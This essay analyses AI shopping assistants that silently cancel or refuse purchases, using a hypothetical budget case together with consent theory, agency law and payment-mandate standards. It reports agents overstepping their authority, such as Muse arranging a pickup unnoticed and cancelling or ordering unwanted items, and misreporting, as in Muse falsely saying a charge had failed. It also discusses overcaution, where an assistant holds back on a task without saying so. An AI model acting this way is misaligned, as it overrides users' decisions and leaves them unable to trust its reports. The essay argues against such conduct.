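# Shopping assistants that cancel purchases without telling the user, and what this means for consent and autonomy

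## How a shopping assistant can stop a purchase

A shopping assistant is software that uses an AI model to choose, place, change or cancel orders for a person. Early versions mostly answered questions about products. By late 2026 several could handle a purchase from search to payment, and some could also undo one. An assistant with these abilities can stop a purchase by declining to place the order, holding it, blocking its payment or cancelling it afterwards. A stop is silent if the assistant doesn't tell the user beforehand or promptly afterwards.

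Most public discussion of shopping assistants concerns those that mistakenly buy something the user did not want. An assistant that stops a wanted purchase raises the question of consent, which is whether the user ever agreed to let the software refuse or cancel purchases on their behalf. It also raises the question of autonomy, a person's control over their own affairs, which includes the freedom to spend more than is wise. Failing to tell the user affects both consent and autonomy, because people cannot object to a decision they don't know about.

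### What the products could do by late 2026

According to Amazon's feature list of October 29, 2026, Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in its own store, recommends and compares products, fills a cart from past orders or a photographed shopping list, and reorders goods on request. If a customer says "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off", it watches the price and then pays with the customer's default payment method. For some goods that only other shops sell, the customer can press a "Buy For Me" button to have Amazon complete the purchase there. The assistant can also skip a recurring delivery or change its interval. Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+*, a help page for the company's voice assistant, lists "Cancel my order" among the commands that assistant accepts.

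Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, reported from Amazon's results that more than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the year to October 2026. General assistants that work across many shops are used much less for shopping so far. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that few customers do much shopping through them yet. He has an interest in that judgement because Amazon had blocked one such assistant, Meta's Muse, from its site about a month earlier.

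Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026, is an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. It uses a browser on a computer in Meta's cloud. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as making a purchase. Muse pays through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. Stripe explains that the user approves the total in the chat, and that if a shop does not accept Link, the wallet issues a single-use card limited to the approved purchase.

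OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, available since July 2025, likewise asks permission before it buys, according to AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*. It can also cancel subscriptions. Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT to cancel Netflix and my other subscriptions* describes using it in 2025 to close Peacock, Disney and Netflix accounts, and warns that some services, including Amazon Prime, block such agents or flag them as suspicious.

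In all of these descriptions, the assistant cancels a purchase after the user asks it to. Amazon's list doesn't include a monthly budget or cancellations that the assistant initiates. Still, an assistant that can check a price condition, look up past orders and carry out "Cancel my order" has most of what it would need to enforce a budget. Muse also has a memory, which Meta says lets it make suggestions unprompted and "act on details that person only mentioned once".

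### Ana and the costume

Suppose Ana tells her shopping assistant to keep household spending under $400 a month. She has spent $388 when she orders a $30 costume that her child needs on Friday, which would bring the month's total to $418. The assistant cancels the order without telling her.

Ana's budget is a standing instruction, a rule that a user gives once for later cases. It sets an amount, but Ana never said whether a costume counts as household spending, or whether the assistant may cancel an order she placed herself rather than just not buy things on its own. She also didn't say what should happen when an order is $18 over budget and there is a deadline.

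Now suppose that Ana never set a limit. The assistant settles on $400 because she has stayed below that amount for several months and once mentioned that money was tight. A limit that the assistant works out from the user's behaviour is an inferred limit. The limit can be set by Ana or inferred, and the assistant can tell her or not, which gives four cases.

| | The assistant tells Ana | The assistant says nothing |
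|---|---|---|
| **Ana set the limit** | *Set and told.* Ana learns that the costume broke her own rule. She can make an exception or buy it elsewhere before Friday. | *Set and silent.* Ana's own rule stopped the order, but she believes the costume is on its way. |
| **The assistant inferred the limit** | *Inferred and told.* Ana learns of the cancellation and of a limit she never set. She can reject both. | *Inferred and silent.* Ana knows of neither the cancellation nor the limit. |

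What Ana has allowed depends on who set the limit. If she hears about the cancellation on Wednesday, she may still have time to reorder, drive to a shop or borrow a costume from a neighbour. If the assistant inferred the limit and cancels without telling her, it may apply the same rule again next month, because she cannot correct a rule she does not know exists.

### Where along the way a purchase can stop

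Ana's assistant cancels an order that already exists. It could have stepped in at other points, and what she would see differs at each.

The earliest point at which an assistant can stop a purchase is before it places an order. Amazon lets customers attach conditions to a purchase. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) gives the company's example of a sunscreen that the assistant adds to the cart if the price drops to $10 and the customer has not bought it in the last two months. If either condition fails, the cart stays unchanged, as the customer expects. But if Ana had asked her assistant to buy the costume and it had decided not to, she would see the same unchanged cart and could not tell that the assistant had decided against the purchase. An assistant can easily tell the user about a problem with an order. When AARP's writer tried Operator, OpenAI's earlier shopping agent, on a grocery list, it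 reported that the supermarket had run out of the ice cream and asked whether another brand of hot dog would do.

An assistant can also hold an order and ask the user to approve it, as Muse is designed to do. The request tells the user about the hold, but if they read it too late, the hold has the same effect as a refusal. Sending more requests may not solve this. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported Meta executives' concern that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex. Muse therefore lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has authorised them before.

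At the payment stage, parties other than the assistant can also stop a purchase. In Muse's case, a separate system called Sentinel sits between the agent and the internet, and Axios reports that it can allow a proposed action, block it, or send it to the user. Banks can also refuse. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*, drawing on Axios reporting from October 2026, names JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley among those moving to restrict agents that appeared to do more in customers' accounts than the customers had requested. The user would normally see a declined payment, perhaps without being told who declined it. The message may also be wrong. In AI Incident Database's *Incident 748*, a user reported that in July 2024 PayPal's chatbot told them about a declined transaction that had never taken place, and they had to call customer service to clear it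 up.

An assistant that cancels an order after it is placed, as in Ana's case, does so when the user has the most reason to believe the purchase went through. For orders that Alexa places, Amazon sends a phone notification and a confirmation email, and Ana would probably have a similar email. The cancellation leaves weaker evidence, such as a changed status in her order history or a charge that disappears or is refunded. Many shops also email customers about cancellations, but the example supposes that Ana does not see such an email. Even if she did, an automatic email from the shop might not tell her that her assistant cancelled the order, or why.

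Users take longest to notice when an assistant cancels a subscription or skips one of its deliveries. A cancelled streaming service usually keeps working until the end of the period the user has paid for. With a skipped delivery of pet food, the user notices when the bag is empty, some weeks after the assistant acted.

### Why a missing purchase is hard to notice

A wrong purchase leaves a charge and usually a parcel. In the best-known early case, from February 2025, Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs when Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, had asked it only to find them. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes a case from November 2026, in which another agent was responsible for 72 eggs delivered to the investor Matt Smith, whose shopping list had no eggs on it. By the agent's own account, it had put four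 cartons of 18 into the cart, and Smith had checked out. If so, Smith missed the mistake when he could have reviewed the cart and noticed it only once the eggs arrived.

A bank record can reveal that a purchase went through even when the assistant says it failed. The Information's *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* describes a reporter's attempt in September 2026 to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica through Muse. According to an AI-written summary, Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), Muse displayed a message that the transaction had failed and that it had not charged the card, but the charge had gone through. When the reporter showed it a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number. It had also booked the same stay twice, and hotel staff had to cancel one booking to spare the reporter a further $408 plus taxes.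 All three incidents involved unwanted purchases, but in this one the user was also falsely told that a purchase had been stopped.

Ana has no such record. A bank statement lists the money that left her account, so a careful reader will find a charge for eggs nobody wanted, but it has no line for a costume that never came. She will notice only if she remembers the order and checks on it. People miss even things that do leave a trace. The Tom's Guide reviewer had forgotten her Peacock subscription until her phone alerted her to the renewal charge, and a subscription that ends triggers no such alert.

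Delegation makes this worse, because a user who hands over a task stops watching it. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and returns when something changes or when it needs approval. A user accustomed to this will reasonably assume that silence means all is well. Meta also offers a full audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do, which ought to include a cancellation, but Ana would need a reason to open it. An order that the assistant never placed might not appear in a log of actions. Payment mandates, which record a user's permission to pay, have a similar gap. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes Google's protocol as keeping evidence for disputed transactions, but here there may be no transaction to dispute.

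The remedies are lopsided in the same way, because they apply only when the user has bought something. Purchases that Muse makes through Link come with cover for damaged or lost goods, refunds after price drops and free returns on eligible items. If the assistant had wrongly ordered a costume, Ana could send it back and recover $30, but none of these remedies makes up for not having a costume on Friday.

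### What the incident records contain

Searches of incident databases, press coverage and user reports up to early December 2026 found no documented case of a consumer shopping assistant silently cancelling an order its user wanted. In the closest match, the personal AI assistant Instinct cancelled a user's flight in the middle of a query, according to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026). Unwanted cancellations like this are unusual among the published errors, but this one would belong with Ana's silent cases only if Instinct also failed to tell the user promptly. In another record, the OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), the agent cancelled a booking that belonged to another customer, not to its own user.

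There is a documented case of an assistant acting silently under a permission the user had already given, though it involved a sale rather than a purchase. In late September 2026, Muse negotiated the sale of a keyboard for Matt Robb of Toronto, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup, all without his realising that anyone was coming. A few days later, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had. By October, EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) had identified a standing message setting that, by Robb's account, had let Muse go ahead. Robb had expected another request for approval before any visit. Ana's position in the set and silent case is much the same, because she gave a general permission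 and the assistant interpreted it more broadly than she intended.

The empty search is weaker evidence than it might seem, because incident databases collect what people notice and report, and a parent whose costume fails to arrive may blame the shop or the courier. But there is also a commercial reason to think such cancellations are rare. Constantin reported that Jassy told analysts that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who do not. The figure does not prove that the assistant causes the extra spending, since heavy shoppers may be keener to use it, but a retailer gains little from an assistant that discourages or cancels orders. The incentive to avoid cancellations is weaker for an agent that users pay for directly, as some Muse users do at $20 or $100 a month. Nobody has shown that assistants already behave as in Ana's case, so for now it is a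 design question about what assistants with these abilities should do.

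## The view that stopping a purchase needs the user's permission

On the strictest view of Ana's case, the assistant should have asked her before it cancelled the costume. Neither a budget on file nor a good guess about what she wants would be enough. The assistant should have told her that the order would take her to $418, asked whether to cancel it, and let the order stand if she didn't answer.

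On this view, Ana's order should stand unless she agrees to cancel it, because she has already decided to buy. Meta and OpenAI have their agents ask before they buy, so nothing is bought if the user ignores the request. The same rule would have an assistant ask before it cancels, and anyone who accepts the rule for purchases needs a reason to reject it for cancellations. Saving Ana money is a weak reason, because she knows things the assistant may not, such as that her child needs the costume on Friday and that she could spend less next week.

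The decision also has some value of its own. Bartholomew (2026), in *What we lose when AI does our shopping*, argues that even mundane purchases let people exercise judgement and look after those they love. He adds that people get much of their pleasure from a purchase while they wait for it. In the silent cases Ana still has that pleasure, but the parcel she is looking forward to isn't coming.

### What would count as consent

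Much of the theory of consent comes from medicine, where a doctor needs permission to do things that would otherwise wrong the patient. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), list disclosure, understanding and voluntariness among the elements of informed consent. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), stress a fourth condition, specificity. People consent to an act under a particular description, so agreeing to one thing is not agreeing to everything that follows from it. A fifth condition, the power to withdraw, appears in the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which was written after the trial of Nazi doctors and lets the subjects of an experiment end it. A $30 order doesn't need a signed consent form, but these five conditions can show what Ana agreed to.

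Consent requires disclosure, so the assistant has to say what it proposes to do before it does it. When Ana set the limit herself, she knew the amount, but nobody told her that the assistant would cancel purchases to enforce it. When the assistant inferred the limit, she knew neither the amount nor how the assistant would use it. A message on Wednesday, after the cancellation, lets her respond to the decision but comes too late for her to consent to it.

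A user can know a rule and still misunderstand what it covers. Matt Robb, for instance, did not expect his message setting for Muse to lead to a pickup. Ana could easily think her budget limits only what the assistant buys, not what she orders herself.

Ana's $400 limit meets the voluntariness condition because nobody pressed her to set it. The condition can't be applied to an inferred limit, because she made no decision about it. It would matter more if an assistant refused to work for users who did not let it cancel their orders.

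On this view, permission must be specific, and Ana never mentioned cancelling when she set her budget. People can give specific permission in advance, as Amazon's customers do when they ask for certain headphones at 30% off.

*Withdrawal.* Ana can change her budget whenever she likes, but she can only reverse a cancellation she has heard about.

| | Disclosure | Understanding | Voluntariness | Specificity | Power to withdraw |
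|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Set and told** | Of the limit only | Partial | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Set and silent** | Of the limit only | Partial | Yes | No | For the limit, not for this order |
| **Inferred and told** | No | No | No decision to assess | No | Yes, after the fact |
| **Inferred and silent** | No | No | No decision to assess | No | No |

None of the four cases meets every condition. Telling Ana about the cancellation improves her position a good deal, but on this view she still did not agree to it. The assistant would have had to hold the order and ask her.

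### What a silent stop does to autonomy

The conditions explain why Ana did not consent. Philosophers give at least three accounts of what she loses besides the costume, and the accounts differ on whether that loss remains when stopping the purchase benefits her.

The simplest reason to require permission is that stopping a purchase interferes with the user's choice. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin described one kind of freedom as the area within which a person can act without deliberate obstruction by others. Ana's choice to buy the costume fell within that area, and a company's software undid it by design. If she knew, the interference might be slight, since she could order again. It is more serious because she wasn't told, so she doesn't look for another way to get the costume.

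In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that the harm lies in the power to interfere, whether or not anyone uses it. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master may never give an unwelcome order, but who still lives at the master's mercy. Pettit calls this domination and defines freedom as its absence. On this view, the harm to Ana begins when the assistant gains the ability to cancel her orders on grounds she cannot check, and it is present even in months when she spends $300 and the assistant cancels nothing. Cancelling an order without telling her is an especially clear case of domination, because she has no chance to contest it.

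Ana is freer than a slave because she can delete the app, but she would need to know that she had a reason to delete it. A more serious problem for the strict view is that Pettit's account doesn't require permission each time. He describes a person who gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. If the friend refuses to return it sooner, the friend interferes with the drinker but doesn't dominate them, because the drinker set the terms and can end them. Pettit would have little objection if Ana had knowingly given her assistant the power to cancel purchases and could take it back.

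Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a third account in *Online Manipulation* (2019). They define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions that exploits a weakness in how the person decides. This definition fits the cancellation poorly, because Ana had already decided and the assistant blocked her decision without influencing it. It fits much better on Thursday, when she passes a costume shop and doesn't go in because she believes her costume is on its way. The weakness is the ordinary habit of assuming an order is fine unless told otherwise. After a few such months, she might wrongly conclude that the shop she ordered from is unreliable and stop using it.

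Suppose the stop helps Ana, because spending the $30 would have made her rent payment bounce. The assistant has still interfered, but someone who cares about interference may decide that the rent matters more than the lost freedom. Pettit's objection still applies, since the kindly master also does his slave good. The objection from hidden influence also applies until the assistant tells her about the stop. A defender of helpful silent stops therefore has to do more than show that they help.

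### Whether people want to choose for themselves

These accounts matter more in practice because people care about more than which products they receive. Bartholomew cites a study in which people booking travel, once told that their choices could be predicted, deliberately picked options that went against their own stated preferences. He interprets this as reasserting their independence.

He doesn't name the researchers, but the finding matches experiments by Schrift and colleagues. *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (André, Carmon and colleagues, 2017) summarises those experiments but does not mention travel. In them, people who believed that a computer program could predict their choices from their measured preferences chose options they liked less. People who were told instead that the program could determine how consistent their choices were with those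 preferences kept to their favourites. The effect also disappeared when the researchers asked people to rank the options rather than choose one. The rankings suggest that people's tastes had not changed, and the second group's choices suggest that the first group did not simply resent being measured. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer autonomy violations and coming AI backlash*, researchers behind a study with the same result explain it as an attempt to regain a sense of autonomy.

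Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) point out that confident people who worry about what others would pick can insist on choosing simply to get what they prefer. That can't explain participants who gave up the option they preferred. They seem to have valued making the choice more than getting a better trip or product. If Ana is like them, an assistant that correctly works out that she would rather stay under $400 still hasn't given her the say she values.

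The experiments measured neither unwanted purchases nor unwanted cancellations, and neither Bartholomew nor André and colleagues report how large the effect was. More fundamentally, the participants reacted because somebody told them about the prediction. In the silent cases nobody tells Ana, so she still feels autonomous while the assistant takes away some of her actual control, and a survey of contented users would not detect that loss.

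Other evidence shows that people sometimes prefer not to choose. André and colleagues describe interviews with parents whose babies had died in intensive care. In France the doctors had decided whether to withdraw life support, while in the United States the parents had to. The French parents reported less distress and coped better with their grief, though some wished they had been more involved. Shopping is very different, but the interviews show that making every decision oneself can be a burden. The French parents knew who had decided, and most were grateful to the doctors, so the interviews don't support cancelling without telling the user. Shoppers seem less willing to hand over decisions. Bartholomew cites a survey by the consultancy Bain & Company in which most consumers did not want an AI agent to complete a purchase on its own. The survey was about buying, so it doesn't show what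 they would think of cancelling.

### How payment systems record permission

The payments industry has already built much of this view into software for purchases. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of shared rules that lets shops and payment companies check what a user has authorised an agent to buy. AP2 records that permission in a mandate, a digital document that the user signs cryptographically so that others can detect later changes.

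In the first version of AP2, an Intent Mandate covered purchases made while the user was absent, and a Cart Mandate recorded the user's approval of an exact order. The specification uses concert tickets as an example.

1. The user asks for two tickets to a July show in Las Vegas, as close to the stage as possible, for at most $1,000.
2. The agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy. The user confirms with a fingerprint or a similar check and signs the Intent Mandate, which can contain the agent's understanding of the request in plain language, the payment methods it may use and an expiry time.
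3. The agent sends the Intent Mandate to the seller. If three kinds of seat fit the description, the seller may supply the cheapest or insist that the user come back and choose.
4. If the user comes back and picks the seats, the seller signs the cart as a promise to fulfil it. The user then signs it too, which completes the Cart Mandate.
5. A separate Payment Mandate tells the card network and the bank that an AI agent took part and whether the user was present.
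6. The payment goes through, and the agent gives the user a receipt.

The steps match the conditions of consent quite closely. Repeating the request back helps with disclosure and understanding, the signed cart makes the permission about as specific as it can be, and the expiry time keeps an old permission from lasting indefinitely. If there is doubt, the seller can send the question back to the user. According to *The Next AI Frontier*, an overview by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the threshold question in a dispute is whether the agent stayed within the authority the consumer gave it, express or implied, and mandates provide evidence on that point.

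The names have since changed. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body known for its sign-in standards, announced that it would develop standards for agent payments from AP2 and a similar system from Mastercard. Google released version 0.2 when it handed AP2 over. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate covers how it pays, and each can be open or closed. An open mandate contains the user's limits for purchases the agent makes alone. A closed mandate authorises one particular order. The open Checkout Mandate serves the same purpose as the old Intent Mandate, and the closed one serves that of the Cart Mandate. When the user is away, the agent signs the closed mandates, and the seller and payment companies check them against the user's limits.

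One of the available limits is a budget. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the check adds the requested amount to everything the agent has already spent under the same mandate and fails if the sum is over the maximum. If Ana's assistant had spent her $388 under one mandate and then submitted the $30 costume, the total would be $418, which is over the $400 maximum, and the check would fail. The company checking the payment would then have to issue a receipt with an error code. AP2 therefore creates a record when a seller or payment company refuses a purchase, but the receipts go to the assistant and the payment companies, so Ana would learn of the refusal only if the assistant told her.

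Version 0.2 provides for no record when the assistant itself decides against a purchase. Every receipt refers to a closed mandate that the agent has presented, and an agent that holds back never presents one. Ana's open mandate would still show that she had authorised the purchase, but it would expire. The documentation describes notifications as important for keeping the user in control, but it does not require the agent to report purchases it decided not to make. It also defines no mandate for cancelling an order. The first version's guide to disputes also leaves out cases in which the agent failed to buy, though it covers others such as a wrong item, a stolen account and a seller who takes the money and never ships.

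EMVCo, the technical body behind the specifications for chip cards, also focuses on transactions. It has released a draft framework for card payments by agents, which would give the companies involved in a payment access to information about what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says such records must show what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds.

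The focus on transactions is understandable, since payment systems exist to move money safely. But one of AP2's principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", and a cancellation based on an inferred limit is an inferred action. Developers can also define new types of AP2 mandate, so they could create one that permits an agent to cancel orders over a set amount. For refusals, Aashis Luitel proposes in Fortune that users be told in a plain-language receipt that an attempted purchase was blocked and why. His example is an unwanted purchase that a shop stops at checkout, but Ana would need the same kind of receipt for a purchase her assistant never attempted.

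### The objection that not buying is only an omission

Someone might accept all this for purchases but deny that it applies to stopping them. They might argue that spending Ana's money without permission does something to her, while stopping a purchase leaves her as she was. Many philosophers do think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

Cancelling an order, however, is something the assistant does. Jeff McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) describes a parallel case. A worker seals a leaking pipe that would have poisoned a town's water, then returns a year later and removes the seal. McMahan argues that the worker kills the people who die, even though he provided the protection himself, because the seal would have kept working without further effort from him. Ana's order was also complete, and the shop would have sent the costume if the assistant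 had done nothing, so cancelling it was more than a failure to help. It was overreach, which means acting further than the user allowed, even though it leaves her with more money.

The objection is stronger when the assistant never places an order that Ana asked for. This is overcaution, which means holding back where the user would have let the assistant go ahead. An AP2 mandate permits the assistant to buy but doesn't oblige it to. It would be odd to say that the assistant needs Ana's consent to refuse, since a neighbour doesn't need her consent to turn down an errand. But a neighbour who agrees to fetch the costume, changes his mind and says nothing until Friday has wronged her, because she relied on him and made no other plan. An assistant that accepts the task likewise takes on at least a duty to tell her if it won't carry it out. So for an order not yet placed, the argument for requiring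 permission shows that the assistant must tell Ana it won't buy, but doesn't settle whether it must buy.

### The objection that Ana accepted the terms of service

A company could reply that Ana gave permission when she installed the assistant, if the terms she accepted allowed the service to decline, delay or cancel orders to help users meet their financial goals.

Such a clause technically discloses the power, but users are unlikely to know about it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for an invented social network. Its terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed the clause. The study was not about purchases or cancellations, but there is little reason to think that people read a shopping assistant's terms more carefully.

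Even a user who read the clause couldn't tell from "financial goals" which orders the assistant would cancel or how it would decide. Luitel describes a related problem with account access. An app may still hold a valid token, a digital pass the user approved weeks ago, that lets it check out today even though the user has just told it only to search. The shop accepts the token and completes the sale. The token shows that the user gave the app access, but not whether they agreed to the particular order. A user who dislikes one clause usually can't withdraw consent to it without giving up the whole service.

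The terms may still protect the company legally, and they could warn users that the assistant has this power. Meaningful permission would take little more effort. When Ana sets her budget, the assistant could ask whether it should also cancel orders she places herself that go over the limit. If she says yes, she has been told about the power, has specifically agreed to it and can change the setting, all before she orders a costume. The strict view is hardest to defend if it requires the assistant to ask her again on the day.

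## The view that a standing instruction is permission enough

People give standing instructions so that they don't have to answer the same question twice. If Ana told her assistant in January to keep household spending under $400 a month, asking her in October whether to enforce the limit would reopen a decision she had already made. She gave her permission when she set the budget, so on this view the assistant may act on it without asking her again.

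An assistant that asks Ana about every order saves her the typing but still leaves her to make every decision. If her household places 40 orders a month, she gets 40 messages, and she can't answer the later ones sensibly without keeping a running total, which is the job she wanted to hand over. She may also start approving orders without thinking, as Meta's executives feared Muse users would.

People often let other people make such decisions. An office manager who tells a clerk to keep stationery under $2,000 a quarter expects the clerk to turn down a request for a $300 fountain pen without calling to ask. The clerk has to judge what counts as stationery and whether the limit is flexible, but nobody would accuse the clerk of acting without permission. Judges have long had to decide how far such helpers may go, and their rules, known as the common law of agency, support this view but attach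 conditions to it.

### What an agent may decide alone

In law, agency is a relationship in which one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. DeMott and Tan (2025) describe it as consensual, because both sides must agree to it, and fiduciary, because the agent owes the principal loyalty. The agent can change the principal's legal position, for example by signing a contract, and the principal keeps the right to control what the agent does.

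According to Kleinberger (2011), a computer program such as a shopping assistant cannot be an agent in this sense, even when it serves as a go-between. The duties would fall on the company that provides the assistant, if they fall on anyone. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a series on the law of shopping agents, Stern and Greenwood treat the provider as a possible legal agent of its customers.

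Courts decide whether one party is another's agent from the facts of the relationship. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) discusses a suit against Priceline by customers who had bid for hotel rooms. Priceline accepted a bid only if it could get the room for less, and it kept the difference without telling them. A federal appeals court held that Priceline was not their agent, partly because customers had no control over the booking after bidding. Ana can change her budget or give new orders at any time in the month, so her provider looks more like an agent than Priceline did. Even if a court disagreed, agency law would still be a well-developed account of what people permit when they delegate.

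The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the case law on agency in a Restatement that US courts often follow. Under section 2.01 of the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes, from the principal's words or conduct, that the principal wants it done. Authority is express if the principal spelled the act out. Section 2.02 adds implied authority, which covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2024), a driver whose employer sends him across the country with a package may buy gasoline at the employer's expense, but not a gaming system. An office assistant asked for a cup of coffee may not come back with a $12,000 espresso machine.

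Implied authority can reach further than the principal expects. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) concerns homeowners whose roofers ordered and opened shingles with contract terms printed on the packaging. The court held the homeowners to those terms because buying and opening the shingles was part of the roofers' job. In a Nebraska case that Open Casebook reprints, Frank Koricic had signed medical forms for his elderly mother for years with her permission. When she moved into a nursing home, he signed her admission papers and an optional agreement to settle disputes by arbitration. The court held that his authority covered the required admission papers but not the arbitration agreement, which gave up her right to go to court.

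To keep Ana's spending under $400, the assistant has to stop buying things on its own once the money runs out, so she has authorised it to do that. Cancelling an order she placed herself is closer to signing the arbitration agreement. The cancellation takes away something she chose, and it was unnecessary because the assistant could have held the order and asked her.

There is much less support for cancelling a purchase when the assistant has only inferred the user's permission. Open Casebook describes an office assistant who reads in a trade magazine that bike shop owners like their staff to fetch coffee, and who then charges a cup to the owner's account. The assistant probably lacks authority, because the idea came from the magazine and not from the owner. Ana's purchase history is better evidence than a magazine, and a person's conduct can express a wish. But several months of low spending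 don't show that she wanted anyone to stop her from spending more.

### What an agent must report

Agents who use their discretion must also tell the principal how they used it. Section 8.11 of the Restatement requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want or that matter to the agent's duties. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, explains that these include facts about the agent's own actions and inaction. In one of her examples, a Delaware court held that Yahoo's chief executive may have breached this duty by not telling the board about changes to her second-in-command's pay.

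The same reasoning covers an assistant that never places an order and doesn't tell the user. An agent may resign at any time by telling the principal, but an agent who stops working and chooses not to say so breaches the duty of loyalty. DeMott cites a 2012 US Supreme Court case about a death row prisoner whose lawyers had abandoned him. He missed the deadline for his appeal because he believed they were handling it, and the court refused to hold him responsible for their failure. Far less is at stake with a costume, but Ana would also miss her Friday deadline because she believed the assistant was handling the order.

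The duty doesn't cover information the agent must keep secret for someone else, or news the principal has declined to receive. Ana might well tell her assistant not to bother her about every bag of coffee it skips, and its silence about coffee would then follow her wishes. But setting a budget doesn't amount to declining news of cancellations. Agency law therefore supports the set and silent case much less than the set and told case, even if Ana's budget did authorise the cancellation.

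A contract can remove much of this protection. One of the auction cases DeMott collects comes close to a silent cancellation. The owners of a painting attributed to Théodore Rousseau gave it to an auction house to sell. Before the sale, the house privately agreed with a collector that he could return the painting if an expert later rejected the attribution. The collector won the auction, an expert rejected the attribution, and he returned the painting. The owners objected that nobody had told them about the agreement, but they lost because their contract let the house rescind a sale in its "sole discretion". In another case, a coin collector said he had told Sotheby's to keep a certain expert away from his sale. The court held that Sotheby's had no duty to obey him or to tell him it hadn't, because the contract gave it "complete discretion" over experts.

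A shopping company could put similar words in its terms, though consumer law might not let it rely on them. DeMott explains that these clauses work by placing the act outside the agency relationship, so the auction house was exercising its own contractual right when it undid the sale. A company that cancels Ana's order under such a clause can therefore no longer say it was only carrying out her instruction.

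### What "under $400" leaves open

An agent who knows what the principal meant by an instruction must go by that meaning. Otherwise, under section 2.02, the agent should read the words as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the circumstances. Ana's budget leaves at least four questions to settle this way. She never said whether a costume counts as household spending, whether the limit covers orders she places herself, or whether the $400 is a hard cap or a target. Going $18 over hardly matters if she just wants to spend less, but it could matter a lot if her rent comes out of the same account. She may also take some exceptions for granted, such as medicine or something a child needs by Friday.

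Her instruction supports the cancellation only if the strict answer is right for all four questions. If the assistant is 80% sure of each strict answer and the answers are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The answers probably aren't independent, since someone who is strict about one thing tends to be strict about others. That raises the chance, but it can't go above 80%.

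A longer instruction would help only up to a point. If Ana makes an exception for things the children need, the assistant still has to decide whether a costume counts as a need. Stern and Greenwood warn that shopping agents can easily exceed their authority by filling gaps in what the user told them. Their concern is unwanted purchases, such as 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, but a gap in a budget instruction can just as easily lead to an unwanted cancellation.

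A further difficulty is that Ana's order for the costume was also an instruction, and it was later and more specific than the budget. Section 8.09 requires an agent to comply with all the principal's lawful instructions. The principal can give new ones at any time, even if that breaks an earlier agreement with the agent, and DeMott writes that the agent must interpret them in light of what the principal wants now. A human assistant who cancelled the order because of something Ana said in January would be ignoring her more recent request.

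A defender of standing instructions can fairly reply that Ana may have lost track of her spending. In that case, she hasn't changed her mind about the limit and would be glad of the cancellation. But the order would be the same whether she forgot her total or deliberately made an exception, and only Ana knows which she did.

### When to ask and when to act

The clerk with the stationery budget doesn't phone about the fountain pen but might phone about an expensive chair cushion that a colleague needs for a bad back. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out a rule for deciding when to ask, which designers can build into software. Professor Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, still presents the paper as the foundational framework for systems that act unprompted.

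Horvitz tested the idea in LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's Outlook email software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, having learned from about 1,000 example messages. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The choice depended on the value, or utility, of each possible outcome. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then

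expected value of acting = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The expected value of doing nothing has the same form, with the values of doing nothing in place of those of acting. Setting the two equal gives the probability above which the program should act:

threshold = cost of a wrong action ÷ (cost of a wrong action + gain from a right one)

If a wrong action harms the user three times as much as a right one helps, the program should act only when it is more than 75% sure the action is right. Asking is usually better than a wrong action and worse than a right one, so the program should ask when its confidence is in a middle range.

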